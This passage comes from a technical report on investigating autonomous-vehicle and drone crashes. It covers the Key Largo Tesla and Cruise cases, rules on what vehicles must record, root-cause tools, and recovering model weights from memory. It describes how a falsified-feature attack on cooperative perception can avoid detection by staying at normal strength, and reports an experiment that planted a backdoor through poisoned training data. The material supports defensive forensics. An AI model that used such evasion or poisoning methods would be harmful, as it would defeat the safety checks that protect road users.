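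Each defence was set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance. CAD detected 5 to 13% of the attacks in recorded traffic, and two defences that compare whole feature maps detected 4 to 8%. Shifting a car changes less than 0.3% of a feature map, so it barely affects the average across the map.

PoseGuard, their own defence, examines only vehicles that could affect the car's next manoeuvre. It compares the combined detection with what the car detects alone, and if the two differ, it compares the senders' feature maps around that vehicle. It detected 58 to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and 49 to 53% in real recordings.

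PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker amplifies the false features to outweigh the genuine ones. An attacker who knows this can leave the false features at normal strength. The table compares the amplified and unamplified attacks in single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 m. An attack counted as successful if the detected vehicle overlapped its intended false position by more than half.

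| Detection model and data | Amplified: success | Amplified: detected | Normal strength: success | Normal strength: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75% | 96% | 42% | 9% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 94% | 99% | 68% | 15% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 93% | 98% | 62% | 10% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 76% | 81% | 58% | 9% |

The attacker succeeds less often but becomes almost undetectable. The success rates are somewhat inflated, because the true and false positions overlap after a small shift. A weaker attack that hardly moved the detections still had a success rate of 9 to 19%. The driving tests used the amplified version, so it is unclear how often the less detectable one would make a car brake.

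### When the car's own data may be false

CAD and PoseGuard both use the car's own sensors as a reference, which fails if an attacker has deceived those sensors too. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous frame instead. Traffic changes little between frames, so the method measures how many detected objects match from one frame to the next. This similarity was about 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely above 0.3 under attack.

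When the similarity drops, the method divides the vehicles into two groups, combines the data within each group and compares both results with the last good frame. A group that passes probably contains no attackers. If the division is random and there are *k* attackers, the probability that a group contains none of them is about 1/2^*k*. About half of the groups pass if there is one attacker and a quarter if there are two, so the software can estimate *k* from the pass rate. It then excludes the *k* vehicles whose groups have passed least often.

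The method needs about 2.5 checks per frame however many vehicles take part, and it restored detection precision to between 79 and 87% of its level before the attack. But it assumes the first frame is correct. It also assumes a dishonest vehicle will fail every check, so an attacker who sends accurate data in some frames would pass some of them. It may also miss a vehicle shifted by half a metre, because the vehicle still matches its earlier position.

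### Neighbouring cars as witnesses

After a crash, data from other vehicles can give investigators an independent view of the road. If two other cars detected a cyclist where the crashed car's model detected nothing, the model or its sensors probably failed. A valid digital signature on a false message is also strong evidence of its source, but it doesn't prove intent, because the sender's own lidar may have been spoofed.

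This evidence exists only if someone stores it. Each hour, the data from one sender would take up 58 megabytes for the object list in the earlier example, about 360 megabytes for CAD's maps at ten maps a second, and 35 gigabytes for raw scans. Object lists take up little space but do not contain the measurements behind each detection. To interpret a feature map, investigators would also need the version of the model that produced it.

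Each car needs to store its own sensors' detections separately from the combined result. Suppose C sends a false detection of a van to A and B, and both store only their combined detections. All three logs then contain the van, and investigators could mistake C's detection for three independent ones.

The records also have to agree on time. In Lin and colleagues' system, each message contains the sender's position and a timestamp, but a clock error of 100 milliseconds misplaces a car travelling at 50 mph by 2.2 m, which is enough to matter at a junction. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested CAD by delaying half of the lidar frames by 100 milliseconds. CAD detected 60% of added objects with its timing correction and 35% without it. Investigators can make a similar correction after a crash if two cars recorded the same event, such as a third car starting to brake. If the cars shared no view before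 the crash, aligning their records depends on the accuracy of their clocks.

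## The Key Largo crash and the rules on what a vehicle must record

Investigators can use stored data only if they can find it, and after a crash the manufacturer may be the only party that knows where to look. On the evening of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for his dropped phone.

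In the lawsuit that followed the crash, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disputed what the car had recorded, who had the recording and what it proved. The crash was not an attack, and neither side claimed that anyone had tampered with the car.

### How the crash record went missing

*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla normally obtains crash data. The car's computer packs the data into a single file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index its contents by Autopilot computer ID and trip ID. Tesla can then produce an annotated video of what the car detected and how it planned to respond.

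In May 2023, the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and video. Tesla supplied footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot under either ID. It concluded that the car had never sent one.

In fact, the car had uploaded the snapshot immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers had confirmed receipt. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely did. Unlinking a file removes its entry from the storage index but leaves the contents in place until the computer needs the space. So the data was still in the car, but anything that wrote to the storage could destroy it.

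About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen and the other, the Autopilot computer, held the snapshot. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive but told the investigator the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

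The police still had both computers in 2024, when the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because the computer might update its software and overwrite the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy of the storage. Within minutes he found the snapshot and the confirmation from Tesla's servers, and over the next few days he made an annotated video from the snapshot.

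Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she did not find enough evidence that it had withheld or tried to destroy the data on purpose. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. A Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken deliberate action to delete the copy on the servers. Tesla's lawyer called the handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

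The data could be recovered only because the police had kept the computers for five years and an expert could read them. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What the car detected

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts the parties accepted before trial. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It did not sound a collision warning or apply its emergency brakes.

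The table reconstructs the last few seconds from the distances and times recorded in the snapshot and the logs, using a constant speed of 62 mph.

| Event | Distance from the crash | Time before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | More than 107 m | At least 3.8 s |
| Annotated video shows a detected vehicle | About 52 m | 1.9 s |
| Autopilot shuts itself off with a visual alert | About 46 m | 1.65 s |
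| Annotated video shows a detected pedestrian | About 35 m | 1.3 s |

A car that brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 48 m to stop from 62 mph. If the Tesla had braked fully as soon as it detected the Tahoe at 52 m, it could just have stopped in time. If it had braked half a second later, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 28 mph. A warning at 52 m would have helped less, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would still have hit the Tahoe at about 55 mph.

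The vehicle would have had ample room to stop if it had braked at the time of the earlier radar reading. But a radar reading from a stationary object does not show that the software had recognised an obstacle, because signs and bridges also reflect radar. Investigators would need to know how the software interpreted the reading.

Both sides used the video at the trial. It showed the car planning a path through the Tahoe, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee had time to react. McGee had accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 m) away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

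The record also did not show why Autopilot shut itself off. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking. Resolving that requires knowing how Tesla designed the software as well as what the car recorded.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. The total included $200 million in punitive damages.

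The verdict does not identify a technical cause. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such roads, monitored their attention better, designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane, and given clearer warnings. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) pointed out that nobody could tell which of these arguments the jury had accepted.

Tesla maintained that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. One of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged never having firmly concluded that automatic braking should have activated, and the other accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Sensor recordings cannot establish what a driver would have done in a different car.

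Other records were more relevant to driver monitoring. In the three months that McGee owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often stopped, put the car in park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

Tesla also objected to how much of the trial was spent on the missing snapshot. The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla replied that its conduct after the crash could not show that the car was defective beforehand. This is a reasonable point about the cause of the crash, but the handling of the data still matters because, without the recovered snapshot, neither side could have shown the jury what the car detected.

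Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief asking for the verdict to be reversed. The plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough evidence that there were defects and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

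### The Cruise robotaxi crash

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) beneath it.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car's data, and Cruise published the review in January 2024. Exponent found that the car dragged the woman because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and so made the car pull over. Her lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

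The detailed logs let Exponent follow the error from the camera to the decision to move. The table compares how fully the evidence from each crash answered the six post-crash questions.

| Question | Key Largo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| What happened physically? | Answered | Answered |
| Which component issued the fatal command? | Partly: McGee controlled the speed, but the parties disputed which automatic functions were still active | Answered: the software that responds to collisions ordered the car to pull over |
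| Did the model err? | Disputed: the car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian but planned a path through the Tahoe | Answered for perception: the software misjudged the collision and lost track of the woman |
| Did someone cause the error? | Not investigated | Not investigated |
| When and how did it happen? | Disputed: the plaintiffs blamed design decisions made before the sale | Mostly answered: the fault was in the software before the trip |
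| Which other machines share the fault? | Not answered by this car's data | Answered: Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars |

Exponent could do this because Cruise had the data and gave Exponent access to it. But Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

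### Whether these records could have revealed tampering

Neither investigation had to decide whether someone had tampered with a model. Camera footage could have shown an adversarial patch, but an examiner would have had to replay the frames with and without the patch to prove that it caused the error.

Investigators would need the software that was installed at the time to find out whether an attacker had replaced the model. The Key Largo snapshot recorded what the car detected, which is not enough. The forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage could be more useful if it included the model's weights, because investigators could compare them with Tesla's official release. If a crashed car's computer is switched on, a software update could replace the model, which is another reason to leave it off.

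The comparison would not reveal poisoned training data, because the official release would contain the same fault. If the car kept learning while it drove, its weights would differ from the official release even without an attack, so a mismatch alone would be weak evidence of one.

Investigators would also have to rule out changes to the record. This is easier with two copies, because if the snapshot in the car matches the one on the manufacturer's servers, probably nobody altered either copy after the upload. At Key Largo, this check was harder because the server copy had been lost from Tesla's index, and in both crashes the company controlled much of the evidence.

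### What the law requires vehicles to record

Cars store far more than the law requires. None of the rules in the table requires a manufacturer to save the weights of the model running at the time of a crash.

| Rule | Software version | Raw sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity | Not specified | Not specified |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Must be identifiable for each recorded event | Not required |
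| US event data recorder rule | Not required | Not required |
| US crash-reporting order | Reported after a crash | Not required |
| California's law on autonomous vehicles | Not specified | At least 30 seconds before a collision |
| EU AI Act, logging duty | Not specified | Not generally required |

UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The US does not use it. Manufacturers must take measures to detect and prevent attacks, and must also provide "data forensic capability" for analysing attempted or successful ones, so blocking attacks is not enough to comply. But the regulation does not specify which data the car must store or for how long. A manufacturer could therefore keep network logs that reveal a break-in but no camera frames that reveal an adversarial patch.

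**UN Regulation 157** is more specific but covers fewer cars. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision, so it does not cover Autopilot or OpenPilot. The car must record events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. Such a reason was missing when Autopilot shut itself off at Key Largo.

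The entries must also make it possible to identify the installed software. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to keep a register of approved software versions with data for checking their integrity. Investigators could use the register to find out whether someone had replaced a model, but it would not cover what a model had learned while driving.

**Event data recorders** in US cars store information about a crash, such as speed, braking, accelerator use and whether the airbags opened. The federal rule sets standards for these recorders but does not require cars to have one. It originally called for five seconds of data before the crash, at two readings a second. A December 2024 amendment extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for future cars. Even the longer recording would show that a car failed to brake but not whether its machine-learning model had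 detected the obstacle.

NHTSA issued the US crash-reporting order in 2021 and relaxed it in 2025. The order requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving or driver-assistance system is in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. The report form has a field for the software version, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep this confidential. The order does not require a car to record any particular data, and it depends on companies reporting accurately, which Cruise did not do.

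California's law comes closest to requiring vehicles to store a model's inputs. An autonomous vehicle must save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only and remain available for three years. The law does not cover ordinary driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. Investigators would still need the model's weights from the manufacturer to replay its decisions.

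### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or ten days if someone has died. They must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A rule like this would discourage a company from updating a crashed car's software before investigators examined it.

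The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The logging and incident duties will not apply directly to most vehicles from either date. The AI Act largely leaves cars and civil aircraft, including many drones, to their own EU safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules for these vehicles. Those requirements include logging but not incident reporting, so future vehicle rules could include logging. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

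### What applies to drones

US rules for small commercial drones require the pilot to report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. They do not require a flight recorder, but most drones must broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed, and the location of the operator or take-off point. EU rules also require many drones to broadcast such information.

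Anyone in range can receive these broadcasts, so they may help reconstruct a flight after the drone is lost. They contain no camera frames or information about the model's decisions. They usually report the drone's own estimate of its position, which could be wrong if an attacker spoofed the GPS signal.

The broadcasts can therefore help answer the first of the six questions, but not whether the model erred. To find that out, an investigator depends on logs that the developer or operator chose to keep, or on recovering the model from the drone's memory. PX4 and ArduPilot save detailed flight logs by default, but usually on the drone itself, where a crash can destroy them.

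## Finding the cause from flight logs and replay

A flight log from PX4 or ArduPilot records where the drone was, how far it tilted and what targets its controllers were following, so an investigator can usually see how the drone fell. But ordinary logs do not record which parts of the program ran, so they rarely show what caused a bad command. Researchers have tried to find the cause by tracing the error backwards through the program, or by replaying the accident in a simulator and changing one thing at a time.

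### Tracing a crash back to the code

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *From Control Model to Program*, took the first approach with MAYDAY, an investigation tool they tested on ArduPilot. Five years later, *Systemization of Knowledge* still used MAYDAY as the example of post-crash analysis for drones. MAYDAY suits handwritten controllers because each step in the control equations corresponds to particular lines of code.

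These controllers work in a chain. The position controller compares the drone's target position with its measured position and outputs a target velocity. The velocity controller compares that target with the measured velocity and outputs a target acceleration, which other controllers turn into tilt and motor power. An error in one controller soon disturbs the others, so several look faulty by the time of the crash.

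Before the flight, MAYDAY works out which code computes each quantity in the chain. It then adds instructions that record which parts of that code run in each control cycle. After a crash, the investigation has three steps:

1. MAYDAY searches the flight log backwards from the crash. For each controller, it adds up the gap between target and measurement over a short sliding window, and finds the moment from which the gap stayed large until the end. The controller with the earliest such moment went wrong first.
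2. It infers how the error entered that controller. If the controller's target departed from the planned mission, the likely source is a mission command. If the drone failed to follow the target, MAYDAY checks the measurement against the next controller in the chain, for example by comparing the measured velocity with the velocity implied by the accelerations. A mismatch suggests faulty processing of sensor data. A match suggests a bad setting or an error in the controller's own calculation.
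3. It follows the corrupted quantities back through the record of executed code and lists the code that passed the error along. A person then reads that code to find the bug.

In one test case, a drone picked up a package, and the operator compensated for the extra weight by raising a gain that sets how strongly the drone corrects velocity errors. The drone flew north at a steady 5 m/s without trouble, because there was almost no velocity error to correct. When it turned east, its northward and eastward velocities had to change quickly, the corrections were far too strong, and it crashed.

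MAYDAY found that the velocity controllers went wrong first, at about control cycle 23,267, while the acceleration controllers were still following their targets. It traced the error to the new gain, which the drone had accepted at cycle 13,938, well before the turn. The bug was in the 89 lines of code that MAYDAY listed. The program never checked whether the gain was within a safe range.

Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten simulated accidents, all caused by real ArduPilot bugs. Each time, MAYDAY listed between 22 and 137 lines of code that included the bug. It left 7 to 50 basic blocks (runs of instructions without a branch) to inspect, whereas an analysis without its record of executed code left more than 4,000. The researchers chose accidents whose bugs were already known, so the test does not show how long an investigator would need to recognise an unfamiliar bug in 137 lines.

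Four of the bugs were still present in a later version of ArduPilot, whose developers had added checks before take-off but not during flight. The developers told the researchers that checking every setting might make the program too large for some drones' memory. Every drone with that version lacks the same checks, so a fault found in one may also be present in the others.

The extra recording is practical. On a real four-rotor drone, it raised the logging rate from 15 to 743 kilobytes a second, or about 1.3 gigabytes in a 30-minute flight. It took up 7.6% of each control cycle, and the software still met its deadlines.

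MAYDAY does not establish who caused the accident, because the trace would lead to the same lines of code whether the operator or an attacker changed the gain. Kim and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for sensor spoofing, where the program may have no bug to find.

Faults in a learned controller are hard to trace for a different reason. A neural network runs largely the same instructions whether or not it labels an image correctly, because what it has learned is in the weights. An investigator who followed a list of executed code would arrive at the network's arithmetic, which may have no bugs.

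### Replaying a flight with its wind

Tracing can also fail when the weather contributes to a crash. In an example from *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), an attacker raises the same kind of gain on a delivery drone from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone completes its deliveries for several days, then makes a sharp turn in a strong gust and crashes.

MAYDAY classed every controller as abnormal within 0.1 seconds of the turn and identified the position controller as the first to fail, but the altered gain belonged to the velocity controller. Identifying the velocity controller would still not have been enough to find the cause, because operators had made five other changes to that controller's settings in the meantime.

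Choi and colleagues' RVPlayer replays the flight instead. During the flight, it compares the drone's movement with a motion model, as the physics-based checks do, but it records the residuals as the effect of wind or other outside forces. After a crash, a simulator reapplies these forces while the investigator undoes one change at a time.

In this example, the drone did not crash in the replay when the simulator left out the wind. It would also have survived the gust with its original gain. The gust and the gain change were both necessary for the crash, but the gain change came first, so it is the root cause.

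Choi and colleagues tested RVPlayer on 1,194 attacks involving six vehicles, four of them real, and recorded trips by self-driving cars. They report that it found the cause of every attack with no false positives. MAYDAY could not handle 6 of the 12 attacks that altered settings. RVPlayer also needs less storage, because it records little while the motion model predicts the flight well. In the delivery example, it used 0.17 gigabytes a day, while the built-in log used 4.04.

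This kind of replay is harder for a car in traffic because the simulator has to reproduce the surrounding traffic and run the car's perception software. Unlike a gust, which pushes a drone directly, a pedestrian affects a car only through what the car's software detects and decides.

### A stop sign on a billboard

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) begin *ROCAS* with a Tesla on Autopilot that braked hard because it detected a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. Unnecessary braking like this can cause a rear-end collision. They wanted to identify both the object that triggers such an accident and the software setting that allows it.

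They did not test the billboard case but investigated a similar one involving LAV, a research driving program. LAV stopped in a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked somewhat like a red traffic light. One of its neural networks estimated a probability of around 0.2 that the car should brake, and LAV brakes whenever this estimate exceeds 0.1.

The ROCAS tool first replays the accident in a simulator from the vehicles' recorded positions. It then searches for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident. It favours changes to objects close to the car and in front of it, and it keeps the traffic as similar as possible, since stopping every vehicle would prevent most accidents without identifying the cause. Removing the truck let LAV drive through the roundabout.

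The investigator now has two similar runs, one with the accident and one without. ROCAS compares the messages that the modules sent in each run and gives each pair of corresponding messages a difference score from 0 to 1. For example, a planning message might contain a lane number and a path. If the lane is the same but half the points on the path are completely different, the score is the average of 0 and 0.5, or 0.25. Small differences occur even when the same run is repeated, so ROCAS looks for sudden rises in the score. It traces these rises back from the control commands to the module where the earliest one occurred.

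Finally, ROCAS changes that module's settings until the accident no longer happens, while keeping the car's earlier path nearly the same. The table lists four of its findings.

| Accident | Change to the scene that prevented it | Change to a setting that prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo treats a slow car as stationary and hits it | Car drives at 1.2 m/s instead of 0.98 | Speed below which a car counts as stationary: 0.99 to 0.50 m/s |
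| Apollo stays behind two stopped cars despite having room to pass | One car stands slightly further to the side | Sideways safety margin: 0.6 to 0.2 m |
| LAV brakes for a red truck | No truck | Braking threshold: 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LAV obeys the wrong traffic light | The light is green | Braking threshold: 0.1 to 0.9 |

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. ROCAS found a setting responsible for the accident in ten types, which covered 137 cases (95%). This success rate depends heavily on three Apollo accident types, which made up 116 of the 144 cases. In the two types where ROCAS failed, the software lacked a necessary function, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side, so no change of setting could help.

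Searching for a setting took 76% of the running time, searching for a trigger took 16%, and comparing messages took 7%. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and narrowing the search to one main module leaves 55 to 222. Without this narrowing, the search found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

Changing a setting may prevent an accident even if that setting did not cause it. In the traffic-light case, LAV's underlying error was choosing the wrong light. With a threshold of 0.9, it ignores that light, but it might also ignore a real red light it is only 80% sure about. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes and found that the cars completed more trips than before. But they describe ROCAS as a way to tune settings rather than repair them, and a person must still work out why the accident happened.

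### Reading a drone's own messages

MAYDAY and RVPlayer require changes to the drone's software before the crash. An investigator examining an ordinary consumer drone may have only the standard log, which often includes short written messages about the flight.

*DroPTC* (Silalahi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sorts these messages. One log entry can contain up to ten sentences, of which only one or two may indicate a problem, so the tool first splits each entry into sentences. A language model then assigns each sentence to one of seven classes. Six are types of problem (hardware, software, communication, broken regulations, unsuitable settings and the surrounding environment), and the seventh is for sentences that indicate no problem. The tool also marks the words that most influenced each classification, and merges repeated sentences so that the investigator has less to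 read.

Language models can accurately pick out specific items in drone logs. In *Drone Flight Log Forensics with BERT-based Entity Recognition* (2025), the full-size model, BERT, scored 98.0% and a smaller one 96.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false detections. These scores don't measure how often the models identify the cause of a crash.

DroPTC works on decrypted logs from the phone that controls the drone. The manufacturer DJI encrypts its logs, so an investigator may need special tools to read them. More fundamentally, DroPTC can only classify problems that the drone's software detected. If a vision model classifies a wall as open air with high confidence, the software may not log a warning.

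### Incomplete logs and imperfect simulators

All of these methods need logs that survived the crash, that nobody altered, and that are complete enough. Even an undamaged drone's logs may be incomplete, because flying has priority over logging and a busy processor skips log entries. Choi and colleagues found that 85.6% of log events were missing from a real flight when they turned on detailed logging. At the rate they give for ArduPilot, a 32-gigabyte card fills in six days, after which the system deletes old entries to make room. If an attacker changed a setting a week before the crash, the record of that change may be gone.

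Replay also needs a simulator that reproduces whatever misled the machine. This was easier in the ROCAS tests than it would be after a real crash, because the accidents had happened in simulation. ROCAS records the positions of vehicles, and it can change their colour or remove a building, but it does not record the picture on a billboard. To investigate the Tesla's braking, someone would have to photograph the billboard and rebuild it in the simulator with realistic lighting. If the simulated car then did not brake, the investigator could not tell whether the billboard was irrelevant or the copy was too crude.

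The last requirement is a known copy of the software. MAYDAY needs the source code, and ROCAS needs a version of the driving software that runs in the simulator, with the settings and model weights that the car used. If the car's weights are fixed, the manufacturer can supply them as long as it keeps every release.

### When the model changes during the flight

Online learning removes that known copy. In its simplest form, each new example *x* changes the weights *w* as follows:

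*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*(*w*(old), *x*)

Here *g* is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error on that example, and *η* sets the step size. After 1,000 examples, the drone has a model that did not exist before take-off.

Replaying the crash with the original weights can point to the wrong cause. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a drone learned in flight to treat marked obstacles as clear air. In a replay, the original model would probably recognise the obstacle, so the drone would steer around it. An investigator might then conclude that the model was sound and blame the motors or the wind.

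In principle, the investigator could repeat the learning on the ground, but would need the original weights, every training example in the right order, and any random numbers the software used. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so a single missing camera frame changes the starting point of all later updates. The effect may be small, but measuring it requires the final weights, which have to come from the drone's memory or from updates it sent during the flight.

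### Telling an attack from a mistake

Suppose the logs, simulator and weights are good enough for a replay to identify the billboard as the trigger and the perception module as the source of the error. The billboard could be an ordinary advertisement that the model misread without any attack, it could carry an adversarial patch, or an attacker could have poisoned the training data so that this advertisement triggers a backdoor. In all three cases, removing the billboard prevents the braking, and the first abnormal message comes from the perception module.

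Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, looked for signs of an attack in the vehicle's behaviour. They used a small robot car that follows a track by camera. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, and they repeated each attack ten times. The table gives the average effects, with steering deviation in the software's own units.

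| Condition | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.02 | – | – |
| False steering command | 0.72 | +2% | −0.3% |
| False camera image | 0.34 | +9% | −1% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4% |
| Altered pixels, computed in one step | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Altered pixels, computed in ten steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
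| Dropped camera frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each class of attack has a distinct signature. Dropped frames, for example, slow the system but barely affect the steering, while a false steering command changes the steering but causes little delay. However, they did not test whether a program could use these signatures to identify an attack. Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for the false steering command was 0.71, almost as large as the average.

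The most striking signature, the 3,360% rise in processing time, is partly a result of the experimental set-up, because the car's own computer calculated the altered pixels during the drive. An attacker who prints a patch in advance does not add this load.

The projected lane lines are the best guide to an attack from outside, because the attacker did not touch the software. The steering changed, but processing time and frame rate stayed close to normal. A model that misreads a shadow when there is no attack would probably produce the same pattern. The experiment compared attacks with normal driving and with each other, but not with ordinary perception errors, so it does not show that an investigator could tell an attack from such an error.

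Even a signature that was more common in attacks might not show that a crash was an attack. Suppose it appeared in 90% of attacks and 10% of ordinary perception errors, and that attacks caused one in 100 crashes that resulted from perception errors. Out of 1,000 such crashes, 9 would be attacks with the signature and 99 would be ordinary errors with it, so a crash with the signature would have only about an 8% chance of being an attack. A projector beside the road or a patch on the billboard would be much stronger evidence.

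## Recovering the model from a crashed vehicle's memory

The manufacturer's stored copy is the obvious source for a crashed vehicle's weights, but getting it may take considerable legal intervention, according to Georgia Tech's *The Sherlock Holmes of AI* (2024). The copy may also be encrypted, or on a server in a country where the investigator has no authority. If the model kept learning after delivery, the stored copy is out of date.

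While a model is running, however, its weights are normally unencrypted in the computer's memory. A memory image, a copy of the memory's contents at one moment, can therefore contain the exact model the vehicle was using. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes AiP, a tool that finds the model in such an image and runs it on another computer.

### From a memory image to a working model

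A computer that runs a neural network often has two memories. Main memory holds the program and its description of the network. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic, has its own memory, where the weights form long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. AiP uses the description in main memory to interpret the numbers on the GPU, in four steps:

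1. Find the model. AiP locates the running Python program and goes through the objects that Python tracks in order to free unused memory. It looks for one with a type name such as "ResNet" and checks that it contains the parts of a network. This root object leads to the descriptions of all the layers.
2. Describe the layers. AiP reads each layer's type and the names and shapes of its tensors (arrays of numbers). A tensor of shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, for example, must contain 864 weights.
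3. Find the weights. In the PyTorch framework, each layer's description leads to its weights through a chain of memory addresses. In TensorFlow the chain has gaps, so AiP searches the program's memory for tensors with the right name and shape. It rejects those that the program has already discarded or whose addresses lead nowhere.
4. Rebuild the model. The old addresses are useless on another computer, so AiP creates an empty network with the same layers and copies the weights into it.

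The third step is needed because memory can contain several tensors that look alike. Oygenblik and colleagues' conference slides give an example with two candidates of the same shape, each containing 196,608 numbers. AiP rejected the one with an invalid address.

AiP can also recover the last image the network received, because the program stores its inputs as tensors too. After a crash, this image could be the one that misled the model, if no newer frame has replaced it.

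### Tests on 30 models

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on 30 models, covering five network designs, each in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow. They trained the networks on LISA (traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) or IMDB (film reviews). AiP recovered every layer and weight, up to 94.6 million weights in one model. Recovery took 1 to 11 minutes for PyTorch models and 17 minutes to 6 hours for TensorFlow models.

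The 100% accuracy that the paper claims refers to the recovery, not to the models' answers. One network classified only 64.1% of its test images correctly, both before and after recovery. Two models with the same score could still make different mistakes, so comparing their answers image by image would be a stricter test of whether they are identical.

In the experiment closest to a vehicle that keeps learning, researchers trained two networks continuously and took ten memory snapshots, five minutes apart. They poisoned 10% of the training data during four of these intervals. The trigger had almost never worked before, but by the end of the first poisoned interval it worked about 98% of the time on one network and 100% on the other. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 95% and 98%. An investigator with a snapshot from five minutes earlier would have examined a clean model. The backdoor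 survived two further intervals of clean training.

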